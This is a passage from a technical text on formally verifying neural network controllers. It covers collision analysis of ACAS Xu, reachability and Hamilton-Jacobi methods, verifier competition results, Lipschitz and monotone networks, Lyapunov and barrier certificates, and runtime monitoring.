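Bak and Tran (2022) examined the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They counted an encounter as a collision if the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, the usual criterion for a near mid-air collision. The aircraft started every encounter more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range.

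The assumptions favour the system. The sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, turning at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. A real system would have to cope with pilot delay, sensor noise and intruders that turn. A collision under these assumptions is therefore more informative than a proof of safety, because sensor error and pilot delay cannot have caused it, whereas the proof might not hold with a one-second delay.

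To make the analysis manageable, Bak and Tran rounded the state of the two aircraft before passing it to the network, a step they call state quantization. In the coarsest version, they rounded positions to a 500-foot grid, speeds to steps of 100 feet per second and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. All the states in one cell give the network the same input, so running the network once gives its output for the whole cell. The method doesn't require analyzing layers or nodes, and it works for any type of network.

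They also worked backwards from the collisions. They divided the collision states into about 1.27 million blocks, and for each block the program does the following:

1. It assumes a final advisory and calculates where the aircraft were one second earlier. For a fixed turn rate the equations of motion are linear, so this step is exact.
2. It runs the networks on every grid cell that overlaps those earlier states and keeps the cells in which the network would really have issued that advisory.
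3. It repeats the process from the states that remain, going back another second each time.

If no states remain, no path leads to that block. If some of the remaining states lie beyond 60,760 feet, the rounded system has a path from a permitted start to a collision. Bak and Tran then run the original networks, without rounding, from a point on that path. If the original system avoids the collision, they halve the grid spacing and try again.

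The program usually found collisions in the original system in less than a minute. In one, a slow aircraft gets an advisory to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but they collide anyway. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. They are more worried by a case in which the aircraft is already moving away from the path of an intruder coming up behind it, and the system turns it back into that path. The usual measure of a collision avoidance system compares the number of near-collisions with and without it over many simulated encounters. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened otherwise.

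In a third case, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder passes from −180° to 180°. Both angles point directly behind the aircraft, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause of the collision.

Proofs about single outputs therefore didn't show that the encounter was safe. Proving that the network commands a turn when the intruder is ahead doesn't show whether the turn comes early enough, whether the next advisory reverses it, or whether it leads into the intruder's path. An engineer could add more properties, but choosing the ones that matter requires knowing how the aircraft move.

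Random simulation would have found some of the collisions. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million under the same assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch produced 17 collisions on average. When the altitudes converged, there was about one collision in every 21 million encounters. In 150 million simulations at equal altitude, the aircraft carrying the system never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a collision, but the backward search found a collision in which it flew at 882 feet per second.

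Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, the program checked 3.7 million blocks in about 32 minutes and proved that the rounded system has no collisions in that range. The original system still has collisions between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

The proof applies to the rounded system, and the original networks could still behave differently between grid points. An engineer who wanted to rely on the proof would have to install the rounding in the aircraft. Bak and Tran think this could be attractive for certification, because the network then behaves like the kind of large table it was meant to replace, although it usually performs slightly worse.

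### Following the plant forwards

Most closed-loop methods work forwards from a set of starting states. They use a network verifier to bound the commands the controller could give in those states, then calculate all the states the plant could reach next. They repeat this for each time step and check whether any of the reachable states are unsafe.

The computed bounds can grow even when the plant is settling. For example, the scalar plant's next state is 1.2*x* + *u*, and a network could output exactly *u* = −0.9*x*. If *x* starts between 1 and 2, the next state is between 0.3 and 0.6. A program that keeps only ranges computes 1.2 to 2.4 for 1.2*x* and −1.8 to −0.9 for *u*, then adds them to get −0.6 to 1.5. After another step, the range is −2.07 to 2.34. Its width more than doubles at each step, although the plant's actual distance from the target shrinks by 70%.

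The program has lost the connection between the state and the command, just as intervals lost the connection between the two nodes. The remedy is to describe the set in a way that keeps this connection. If the program writes *x* as 1.5 + 0.5*e*, where *e* can be anything from −1 to 1, the command is −1.35 − 0.45*e* and the next state is 0.45 + 0.15*e*, which gives the correct range. Sets described this way are called zonotopes, and several current tools use them or a more general form called star sets. The computed set is still somewhat too large when the network or the plant isn't linear, so a forward analysis that reaches an unsafe state may be a false alarm.

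Bak and Tran compare their method with an earlier forward analysis of Horizontal CAS, a simpler relative of ACAS Xu. With both aircraft's speeds fixed, that analysis took 227 processor-hours. Theirs took about a minute at the same speeds on a server with 128 processors. But the earlier method could allow for sensor error, imprecise turns and pilot delay, so the two proofs don't cover the same conditions.

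### The worst sequence of errors

Hamilton–Jacobi analysis calculates, for every starting state, how close the plant gets to failure if everything uncertain goes as badly as possible. Let *l*(*x*) measure the distance from failure in state *x*, with zero or a negative value meaning that the plant has failed. For an aircraft taxiing on a runway that extends 10 m either side of the centreline, *l* is 10 minus its distance from the centreline. Let *V*(*x*, *k*) be the smallest value of *l* that the worst sequence of estimation errors can produce from step *k* onwards. At the last step, *V* equals *l*. For earlier steps,

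*V*(*x*, *k*) = min{ *l*(*x*), min over *e* of *V*(*x*′, *k* + 1) },

where *x*′ is the next state if the controller acts on an estimate that is wrong by *e*. A computer works backwards from the last step over a grid of states. If *V* is positive at the start, no permitted sequence of errors leads to failure. The states where *V* is zero or negative form the backward reachable tube, which a safe plant has to stay out of.

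In continuous time, the same idea becomes a differential equation,

min{ ∂*V*/∂*t* + *H*, *l* − *V* } = 0, with *H* = min over *e* of ∇*V* · *h*(*x*, *e*),

where *h* is the rate at which the closed loop changes the state. The hard part is *H*, because the minimum runs over everything the controller might do in response to a wrong estimate.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, applied this to a camera-guided taxiing aircraft like the one described earlier, moving at 5 m/s. A short formula turns the network's estimates of position and heading into a steering command. They measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator, chose limits that covered a given share of those errors, and assumed that any error within the limits could occur at any moment. Starting from the centreline,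 the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds as long as the limits cover no more than 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7%, some sequence of errors takes it off the runway, although they used the same analysis to find other settings of the steering formula that keep it on.

The limits cover 99.68% of the observed errors, but this figure isn't a probability of safety. The proof doesn't apply to any run that includes one of the remaining errors, which are about one in 300. If the camera supplied ten images a second and the errors were independent, nearly half of all 20-second runs would include at least one. Most of those runs might still be safe, because a single bad estimate rarely lasts long enough to matter. But successive images tend to share their errors, and a long series of bad estimates could take an aircraft off the runway. The limits also come from a test set, so they have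 the same weaknesses as any output error measured on a sample.

When the controller itself is a network, *H* is too complicated to calculate exactly. For a simulated rover that drives around obstacles, Lin and colleagues used a network verifier to bound the steering command in each grid cell, over every state estimate the rover might have there. The result is sound but conservative. They also ran 10,000 random simulations from each grid point for the slower expert controller that the network imitates, but these missed many unsafe states that the analysis found. In a simplified test with one obstacle, a forward-style tool accumulated errors, and the region it marked as unsafe was 1.9 times as large as the analysis's region after half a second and 3.2 times as large after two and a half seconds.

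The main limitation is the method's reliance on a grid. The taxiing problem has three state variables and needs about a million grid points. At the same resolution, each extra variable multiplies that number by about a hundred. A grid solution is also a numerical approximation, so a strict proof would have to account for the error between grid points.

### Putting a probability on a collision

All these methods give a yes-or-no answer, which is awkward when the controlled system is partly random. An intruding aircraft could make the one manoeuvre that defeats any advisory, and a worst-case analysis would classify the system as unsafe, however unlikely that manoeuvre is. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021; not the Katz of Reluplex) instead calculates an upper limit on the probability of failure.

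They divide the input space into cells and use a network verifier to find out which actions the network could take somewhere in each cell. Where it finds more than one, they split the cell, down to a minimum size. Most of the small cells therefore lie along the boundaries between actions, where they are needed. A model of the plant supplies the probability of moving from one cell to another after each action. The limit for a cell *c* is

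*P*(*c*) = max over *a* of Σ *T*(*c*′ | *c*, *a*) *P*(*c*′),

where *a* ranges over the actions the verifier found for *c*, and *T* is the probability of moving to cell *c*′. Cells that overlap the unsafe region have *P* = 1.

The paper's example is an agent that slips as it moves around a pit. It goes in the intended direction 70% of the time and in each of the other three directions 10% of the time. Suppose that in some cell, "up" leads mostly to a cell with a limit of 0.2 and sometimes to cells with limits of 0.5, 0 and 0. The limit for "up" is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19. If "right" leads mostly to the cell with the limit of 0.5, its limit is 0.37. The whole cell gets the higher limit, 0.37, even if the network chooses "right" only in one corner.

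Katz, Julian and colleagues obtained useful limits for collision avoidance networks loosely based on the ACAS X family. Any error in the model's probabilities carries over into the result. A proof that the chance of collision is below one in a million means little if the model understates how often intruders turn. Estimating those probabilities takes data from service, and the sample must be as representative as it would need to be for testing the controller directly. But the data describe how aircraft and pilots behave, so engineers can often collect them before the controller exists.

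### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and all the tools run on rented computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers a year with eight teams and 25 sets of questions. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It won again in 2026, answering 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, answered 92%.

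Some of the 2026 results for α,β-CROWN were:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Average time limit | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simplified quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 27 s | 80 of 80 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing from generated images | 203,000 | 4 | 15 min | 60 of 60 |
| Image classification with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
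| Traffic signs, with weights of +1 or −1 | about 1–2 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 min | 36 of 45 |
| Image classification with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| Image classification with VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,000 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on how many nodes could switch between on and off within the given set of inputs than on the number of parameters. In some of the VGG-16 questions, only a single pixel changes, so most nodes stay as they are. The small transformers, which multiply internal values together, are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks. All 36 answers on traffic signs were counterexamples, so no tool proved any property there.

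The percentages don't predict how well a verifier would do on a new controller, because participants propose many of the questions themselves and some remove the easy ones. The runway network's patch vectors suggest a transformer-like design, and the competition's transformers are deliberately shallow and narrow to make verification feasible.

Verifiers also make mistakes. They lose 150 points for a wrong answer and earn 10 for a right one, but the organisers often don't know the right answer, so they mark a reported proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. In 2026 they recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, far more than the winner, which could be an advance or an error. The team that proposed those questions had removed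 most cases with known counterexamples, and warns that the set may not expose faulty verifiers.

Two of the competition's sets of questions test whether verifiers give correct answers. In one, the organisers know the answers because they built the networks from logic puzzles with known solutions. The other contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss, and NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on it. An engineer who wants to put a verifier's result in a safety case could run two independent tools. It would be better if the verifier output a proof that a much simpler program could check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition.

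### Who writes the properties?

Someone has to decide which properties to prove. The designers of ACAS Xu knew enough about collision avoidance to write sensible properties, but those properties did not cover the collisions that Bak and Tran found. Katz, Julian and colleagues criticise checking whatever properties a designer specifies, and argue for deriving properties from a model of how the controlled system moves.

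One way to do this, used in the competition's quadrotor questions, is to find a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. For the scalar plant under the reference controller, the distance |*x*| is such a function, because it shrinks to 0.3|*x*| at each step. If the function falls everywhere in a region that the plant can't leave, the plant settles at the target. Engineers often train the function together with the controller. They join the controller, a model of the quadrotor and the Lyapunov function into a single network, and use a verifier to check whether the function ever fails to fall. An input–output proof about the combined network is then a closed-loop proof about the plant. In this benchmark, the model of the quadrotor is a small network trained to approximate the real equations, so the proof covers the approximation and not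 the aircraft.

The taxiing questions link verification to output error. The engineers approximate the controller by a set of simple linear formulas, each for one region of states, and ask the verifier to prove that

*Ax* + *b* + *U*₁ ≤ *y* ≤ *Ax* + *b* + *U*₂

for every *x* in the region, where *y* is the network's output and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the permitted errors. This is a limit on the worst-case output error, the quantity that no random sample can establish. The linear formulas, with the error added as noise, can then replace the network in a closed-loop analysis. The verifier confirmed the limit in 59 of the 60 regions tested and found a counterexample in the other.

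### Camera images

The taxiing controller steers by camera. Nobody can specify every image a camera might take from a given position, so the engineers trained a second network to generate an image from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. They placed this generator in front of the controller and verified the two as one network, so the questions about the controller involve only those four inputs.

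The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but a real camera will take others. If the training images contained no puddles, the generator probably won't produce any, so the proof doesn't cover scenes with puddles. Engineers can test how closely the generated images resemble real ones, but only on a sample, so the complete argument is only as strong as that statistical evidence.

A more common approach starts with a real image instead of a description of the scene. The engineer tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same, or nearly the same, under every small change to the image's pixels. For the small transformers in the competition, each colour value may change by up to one part in 255, which is too little to see. For the runway network, such a proof could show that invisible noise never moves a keypoint by more than two pixels. It wouldn't cover haze or low sun,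 which change many pixels by much more, and it would apply only to images very close to the ones checked. It also assumes that the network's answer on the original image is correct.

Engineers can instead specify a physical change, such as a camera's movement. One set of 100 questions covers every image that a camera could take as it moves slightly around an indoor object. α,β-CROWN resolved 99 of the questions, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance an aircraft on approach travels in less than a microsecond. Covering a whole approach would take an impractical number of such proofs.

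Lin and colleagues keep images out of the analysis by replacing the network with limits on its observed errors. This makes the closed-loop analysis possible, but the proof then depends on measured output error, and the image network itself is only tested.

### The network that actually runs

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format can't store the last digit. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and different processors and software libraries add them in different orders. The installed network therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof, which can change the advisory near the boundary between two advisories.

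The competition has had this problem too. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a rule by less than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two tools could therefore give opposite answers to the same question and both count as correct. In 2026, the input had to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers checked the output with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output met the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but its answer couldn't be used to prove another tool wrong. They acknowledge that these rules make borderline results repeatable but don't settle which result is correct on other hardware.

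Some verifiers account for rounding in their calculations. PyRAT's developers say its results remain sound for floating-point arithmetic when the tool, which came third in 2026, runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also allow for rounding by proving a slightly stronger property than they need. For example, if rounding can change a score by at most 0.001, and they prove that the right advisory always wins by at least 0.01, rounding can't change which advisory wins.

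Bak and Tran's method largely avoids the question for the network itself because it runs the network instead of reasoning about it, but the runs would have to use the same arithmetic as the aircraft's computer. Avionics computers often have little memory, so engineers may compress the weights to 8-bit integers. That changes the outputs far more than ordinary rounding does, so a proof about the original network wouldn't apply to the compressed version, which engineers would have to verify separately.

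## Can a controller be built so that its properties are easier to check?

Verifying a network is slow partly because nobody trained it to be easy to verify. Engineers can restrict the network before training, train a proof along with it, or replace it afterwards with something simpler. Each option reduces performance somewhat or suits only some tasks.

### Networks that can't be too steep

A function *f* has a Lipschitz bound γ if its output never changes by more than γ times the change in its input:

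‖*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₂)‖ ≤ γ‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖ for all *x*₁ and *x*₂,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. This is the limit on slope that grid testing needs. If the network that controls the scalar plant has a bound of 2, for example, its error can change by at most 2.9 per unit, since the reference output changes by 0.9.

The simplest way to bound how fast a network's output can change is to multiply the norms of its layers. A weight matrix's norm is the most it can stretch any vector, and ReLU never moves two values further apart. For example, the two-layer network *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) computes the absolute value of *x*. Its first layer turns *x* into (*x*, −*x*), which is √2 times as long, so its norm is √2. Its second layer adds two values, and it stretches a vector most when they are equal, as in (1, 1), which has length √2 and gives 2. This norm is also √2. The product is 2, but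 the network's slope is never steeper than 1.

The product is loose because it assumes that the second layer receives the vector it stretches most. Here that never happens, since *x* and −*x* can't both be positive. A better calculation uses the slopes of the two nodes, *a* and *b*, which lie between 0 and 1. The slope of the whole network is *a* − *b*, so it can't exceed 1. In deep networks the overestimates multiply, so if each of ten layers overestimates by a factor of 1.5, the bound is nearly 60 times too high. Computing the exact value is NP-hard, as Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) note in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, so engineers have to accept some looseness for large networks.

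Engineers can also build a bound in. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its norm, which makes the product 1, and a scaling factor then sets the bound to any chosen γ. The looseness now costs performance. With γ = 1, the absolute-value network would output only |*x*|/2, half as steep as the bound allows. Orthogonal layers avoid some of this loss by using matrices that preserve lengths. Sandwich layers go further and choose the weights on both sides of the activation function σ together:

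*g*(*x*) = √2 *A*ᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹*Bx* + *b*), with *AA*ᵀ + *BB*ᵀ = *I*.

Here Ψ is an adjustable scaling and *I* is the identity matrix. A single weight matrix can stretch its input as long as the whole layer doesn't. A network built this way can compute |*x*| exactly with γ = 1.

Barbara and colleagues tested such controllers on swinging up a pendulum. An unconstrained network had an average return of −153, and one made of Sandwich layers with a bound of γ = 4 had −157. Of the two, only the bounded network could hold the pendulum upright with a delay of a tenth of a second, or with a small measurement error chosen to do the most harm. Tightening the bound to 3 made the controller worse, because the best swing-up strategy switches abruptly between pushing one way and the other.

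*Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) describes training networks to play the video game Pong from images. With Lipschitz bounds of 20 or less, no network trained with spectral normalisation won. A Sandwich network with a bound of 10 won, and it lost only when there was enough random noise to trouble a human player. The paper also reports that image classifiers get worse if the bound is too small.

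These robustness results are measurements, while the bound holds for every input. However, the bound limits how fast the output changes and doesn't ensure that the output is right. For example, a network that always outputs zero satisfies any bound. The bound is also weak for images. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing each of the 216,000 values in a 360 × 200 image by 1/255 is too small to see, but the total change has a Euclidean length of about 1.8. A bound of one metre per unit would still let a position estimate move by about 1.8 m.

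### Outputs that can only rise

A network is monotone if its output never falls when an input rises. Engineers can ensure this by keeping all the weights at zero or above and using activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU. If the output should fall as an input rises, they reverse the sign of that input first.

Such a network is easy to check over a box of inputs. Its output is lowest at the corner where every input is lowest and highest at the opposite corner, so two runs give the exact range without splitting into cases.

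Tests can also limit the error between test points, provided the reference *g* is monotone too. Suppose *x* lies between two tested inputs *a* and *b*, and the error at both is at most ε. Then

*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*b*) − *g*(*a*) ≤ ε + *g*(*b*) − *g*(*a*),

and the same limit holds for errors in the other direction. For the scalar plant, the reference output changes by 0.009 between tests 0.01 apart. Test errors of up to 0.041 therefore prove a worst-case error of 0.05, and nobody needs to know how steep the network is. The stuck controller couldn't have this structure. Its output is right at 1.99 and 2.11 but jumps up to about −0.4 in between, while a monotone network would have to stay between −1.79 and −1.90.

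The project described on CPS-VO relies on deterministic generalisation bounds of this kind, which hold for every untested input and not just with high probability. It also plans to develop new ways to train monotone networks.

The structure also rules out many useful functions. With non-negative weights and ReLU alone, the output can only curve upwards, so it can't level off as a valve command must when the valve is fully open. Engineers can fix this by adding other activation functions, but the task itself must still be monotone. A braking controller fits well, since the acceleration it can safely allow rises with distance and falls with speed. A score for turning left is not monotone, because it doesn't rise steadily with the angle to the intruder. In a camera image, whether a brighter pixel should move a keypoint up or down depends on the other pixels.

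### Training a certificate with the controller

A certificate is a function of the plant's state whose properties prove something about the closed loop. A Lyapunov function *V*, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, proves that the plant settles if *V* falls at every step in a region that the plant can't leave. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, put this in a form that a verifier can check. If *g*(*x*) is the next state under the controller, then for every state *x* in a chosen box with *V*(*x*) < ρ,

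*V*(*g*(*x*)) ≤ (1 − κ)*V*(*x*), and *g*(*x*) is also in the box.

The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly *V* must fall. A plant that starts in the box with *V* below ρ then stays there and settles.

With *V* = *x*², the reference controller multiplies *V* by 0.09 at every step. The stuck controller leaves *V* unchanged for states between 2 and 2.1, so those states are counterexamples. But with ρ = 4 the proof succeeds, because it covers only the states less than 2 from the target. A certificate therefore applies only within a given region, and a very small region may be of little use.

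A barrier certificate proves that a plant under a fixed controller never enters an unsafe set. It uses the same kind of function *h* as a safety filter, but doesn't change the controller's commands. The function must be zero or positive at every permitted starting state, negative at every unsafe state, and rising as the plant moves wherever *h* = 0. Then *h* can never become negative, however long the plant runs.

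In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) trained a controller and a barrier function together for a car following a straight line. The controller had five hidden nodes and the barrier function had ten. They placed a grid of 65,536 points over the possible states and penalised the networks wherever a barrier condition failed or held by too small a margin. When the total penalty reached zero, a solver checked the conditions between the grid points too. The resulting controllers usually respected the safety limits but could be poor in other ways, such as failing to settle.

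Zero penalty on a finite set of points proves nothing about the points between them, so engineers usually repeat a cycle:

1. They train the controller and the certificate on sampled states.
2. A search program looks for states that violate a condition, usually by starting from many points and moving each in the direction that makes the violation worse.
3. They add these counterexamples to the training data and train again.
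4. When the search finds no more, a verifier tries to prove the conditions for every state. If it finds a counterexample, the cycle continues.

The cycle can fail because a correction in one place may cause a violation somewhere else. Li and colleagues also warn that it needs a carefully chosen starting point and may produce networks that are hard to verify. They describe an alternative, certified training, which includes the verifier's bounds in the loss. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the network trained this way was five times faster to verify.

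### How far the proofs reach

The difficulty rises steeply with the number of state variables. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) adds a first stage to find a good starting point for the cycle. This stage trains *V* to approximate a function that sums the plant's distance from the target over a whole run and maps the total into the range from 0 to 1. The function's value is below 1 for runs that settle and exactly 1 for all others, so it marks the edge of the region from which the plant can settle. The training program then samples states from both sides of this edge and enlarges the box as the region grows.

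For a cart balancing a pole, the counterexample cycle never succeeded without this first stage. After the first stage alone, every simulated run settled, but a search still found violations of the Lyapunov conditions. The controller may have worked, but the certificate was invalid and so could not prove that it did. Only the two stages together produced a certificate that passed formal verification. The region it certified had 330 times the volume of the best earlier result, but filled less than 1% of the box used in training.

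Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, made verification faster by building the certificate from Lipschitz-bounded layers. To prove a condition throughout a small box of states, their program evaluates it at the centre and subtracts the most it could fall towards the edges. If only the maximum slope is known, the amount subtracted is proportional to the width of the box. The layers also limit how quickly the slope can change, so the program can use the slope at the centre, and the remaining uncertainty shrinks with the square of the width. In the worst case, the number of boxes needed for an accuracy δ with *n* variables grows like (1/δ)^(*n*/2) instead of (1/δ)^*n*. With four variables and an accuracy of 0.001, that is 10⁶ boxes instead of 10¹², ignoring constant factors.

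| Plant | State variables | Strongest check in Li and colleagues (2025) | Time to prove that *V* falls in Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Full proof in 4 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Cart and pole | 4 | Full proof in 21 hours | 13 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Search found no counterexample | 8 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | Not tested | 9.5 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Over a million simulated runs | Not tested |

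The two columns can't be compared directly, because the networks and the certified regions differ. For the six-variable quadrotor, the 2025 method also proved in 58 hours that the plant can't leave a certain set of states, but it didn't prove that the plant settles. All million runs of the twelve-variable quadrotor settled. By the rule for failure-free tests, that supports a failure probability below about three in a million for starting states drawn in the same way, which is useful evidence but not a proof.

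For the pendulum, Wei and colleagues certified 72–75% of a box that included every angle and speeds up to 3 radians per second. A conventional controller designed from a linear approximation reached 23%, and an earlier neural method 29%. Certification reduced performance only slightly. The certified controller settled the pendulum in 9.7 seconds on average, compared with 11.4 for the conventional controller and 8.5 for the earlier network, and it used the least control effort. But the task is fairly easy, because gravity exerts a torque of at most 9.8 N m on this pendulum and the motor can supply 15, so the motor can lift the pendulum directly from any angle.

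*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks whose outputs are positive away from the target by construction, so the verifier has fewer conditions to check. The paper leaves plants with more state variables to future work.

### Checking a certificate while the plant runs

Most of the states in a full proof are ones that a particular run never visits. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore check a barrier certificate only where the plant could go next. At each step, their monitor does the following:

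1. It calculates every state the plant could reach within a set time, using known limits on the commands. It doesn't need to know how the controller works.
2. If none of those states is unsafe, the plant carries on.
3. Otherwise, the monitor finds the part of the barrier's boundary that lies within reach and checks the conditions there. The barrier is a ReLU network, so it is linear in each small region and the checks are quick.
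4. If a condition fails, the monitor raises a warning and can hand control to a fallback.

They tested this on a simulated satellite that has to approach another while staying within a safe corridor. The state has six variables. An offline verifier ran out of time after two hours on one barrier network, which had eight layers of 16 nodes. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100-millisecond control interval. It found violations in 5 of 323 runs with a four-second lookahead, and in 164 with a 20-second lookahead.

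A warning means only that the certificate failed at some state within reach, and the satellite might have stayed in the corridor anyway. An operator might still find it unacceptable if half of all approaches set off the fallback. A shorter lookahead gives fewer warnings but leaves less time to act, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a plant close to the boundary may not be saved in time. Their guarantee also requires every check to finish within one control interval, and an average check time of 16 milliseconds doesn't show that every check does.

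### Replacing the network with a tree or a formula

A decision tree chooses an output by applying a series of simple tests, such as whether the intruder is closer than 2,000 feet and whether it is on the left. Each path ends in a leaf that gives the output. Engineers can extract a tree from a trained network with a procedure much like DAgger. They use the network as the expert and train the tree to match the network's outputs in the states reached when the tree is in control.

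VIPER, an extraction method that Osbert Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, also gives more weight to the states where a mistake would do the most harm. It measures that harm as the difference between the network's estimated returns for the best and worst actions. If every action leads to nearly the same return, a bad choice does little harm. A few seconds before a collision the difference is large, so VIPER uses more of the tree's tests on such states.

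The resulting tree is much easier to verify than a network. Each leaf covers a box of inputs and gives one output, so a tree with 1,000 leaves needs only 1,000 simple checks for most input–output properties. Formulas can be easy to check for a similar reason. Zhao and colleagues mention work that turns network controllers into short programs so that engineers can verify them with methods for ordinary software.

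The main drawback is a loss of precision. A standard tree compares one variable at a time with a fixed number, so it approximates a smooth boundary with steps. For example, the stopping distance of a car that brakes at 6 m/s² rises from zero to 33 m as its speed rises from zero to 20 m/s. A tree would need about 17 steps to follow that curve to within a metre. With more variables the steps multiply, and a tree with thousands of leaves is hardly readable. A tree that tests individual pixels of a runway image wouldn't be readable either.

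Engineers usually measure fidelity as the share of states in which the tree and the network choose the same action. Because this is an average, a tree with 99% fidelity could still disagree with the network in the encounters that matter most for safety. Fidelity may also be lower in the states the tree reaches when it is in control. Comparing the average returns of the tree and the network helps, but it can also hide rare failures.

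How closely the tree needs to match the network depends on which one engineers install in the aircraft. If they install the tree, they can verify it directly, and a disagreement with the network may be an improvement. If they install the network and use the tree only to explain it, a proof about the tree applies to the network only if they also have a worst-case limit on the difference between the two.

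A readable controller still needs a proof, as the pendulum formulas with their endless orbits showed. Suppose the scalar plant, *x*′ = 1.2*x* + *u*, is controlled by the one-line rule "output −1 if *x* is positive and +1 otherwise". The rule always pushes in the right direction, and from 4 the plant moves to 3.8 and keeps approaching the target. But from 6 it moves to 6.2 and never comes back. The rule is easy to understand, but finding this failure requires working out how the plant responds to it.

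### When the plant differs from the model

All the closed-loop proofs here use a model of the plant, and a real aircraft never behaves exactly like its model. If the real scalar plant multiplied its state by 2 instead of 1.2, the distance would grow by a factor of 1.1 at every step under the reference controller, and a correct proof about the model would not apply to the real plant.

Robust control answers this by proving the conditions for every plant within a stated distance of the model. Suppose engineers know only that the factor is between 1.1 and 1.3, and that gusts shift the state by up to 0.05. In the worst case, the next state is at most 0.4|*x*| + 0.05 from the target, so the plant ends up within 0.05/0.6, or about 0.08. Li and colleagues give a general form of this argument for any bounded disturbance, and Wei and colleagues use a similar one in continuous time. If *f* is the modelled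 rate of change and the real one differs from it by at most ε(*x*), they require

∇*V* · *f* + ‖∇*V*‖ε(*x*) ≤ −ω(*x*),

where ω(*x*) is a positive margin. The second term is the effect of a disturbance that pushes straight towards higher values of *V*, the worst direction possible. For their pendulum, they allowed for friction and a varying torque of up to 0.1 N m, and checked this condition only in states at least 0.3 from the target. The certificate therefore shows that the pendulum ends up near upright, not that it comes to rest there.

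A larger allowance for model error makes a certificate harder to find. A Lipschitz bound γ on the controller helps by limiting how sharply the command changes with the state, since large changes in the command magnify any error in the model's response to commands. Suppose the model's error is zero at the target and grows by at most 0.05 per unit of state and 0.1 per unit of command. Wei and colleagues' formula then gives an error allowance of ε(*x*) = (0.05 + 0.1γ)‖*x*‖, which is 0.25‖*x*‖ when γ = 2 and 2.05‖*x*‖ when γ = 20.

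Wei and colleagues state that their method can't certify stability for an unknown plant. The guarantee is only as reliable as the bound on the model error, which they leave others to find. If that bound comes from flight tests and holds with 99% confidence, the conclusion also holds with 99% confidence. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) trains a controller from recorded data and verifies Lyapunov conditions for an iron ball held at a fixed height. However, this plant has only three state variables, and engineers can test it thoroughly.

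The certified controllers also receive the plant's state directly. If a landing controller gets its position from the runway network instead, engineers have to include that network's worst-case error among the disturbances.

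## What do a network's structure and internal representations reveal?

Engineers make a network easier to check when they impose slope limits, monotone weights or certificates during training. The runway network has none of these, so learning more about it than its outputs show means examining the internal structure that training produced. Output tests can miss a planted backdoor or fail to distinguish networks that work differently inside. The first attempts to examine networks internally borrowed two checks from conventional software, code coverage and traceability.

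### Code coverage and traceability

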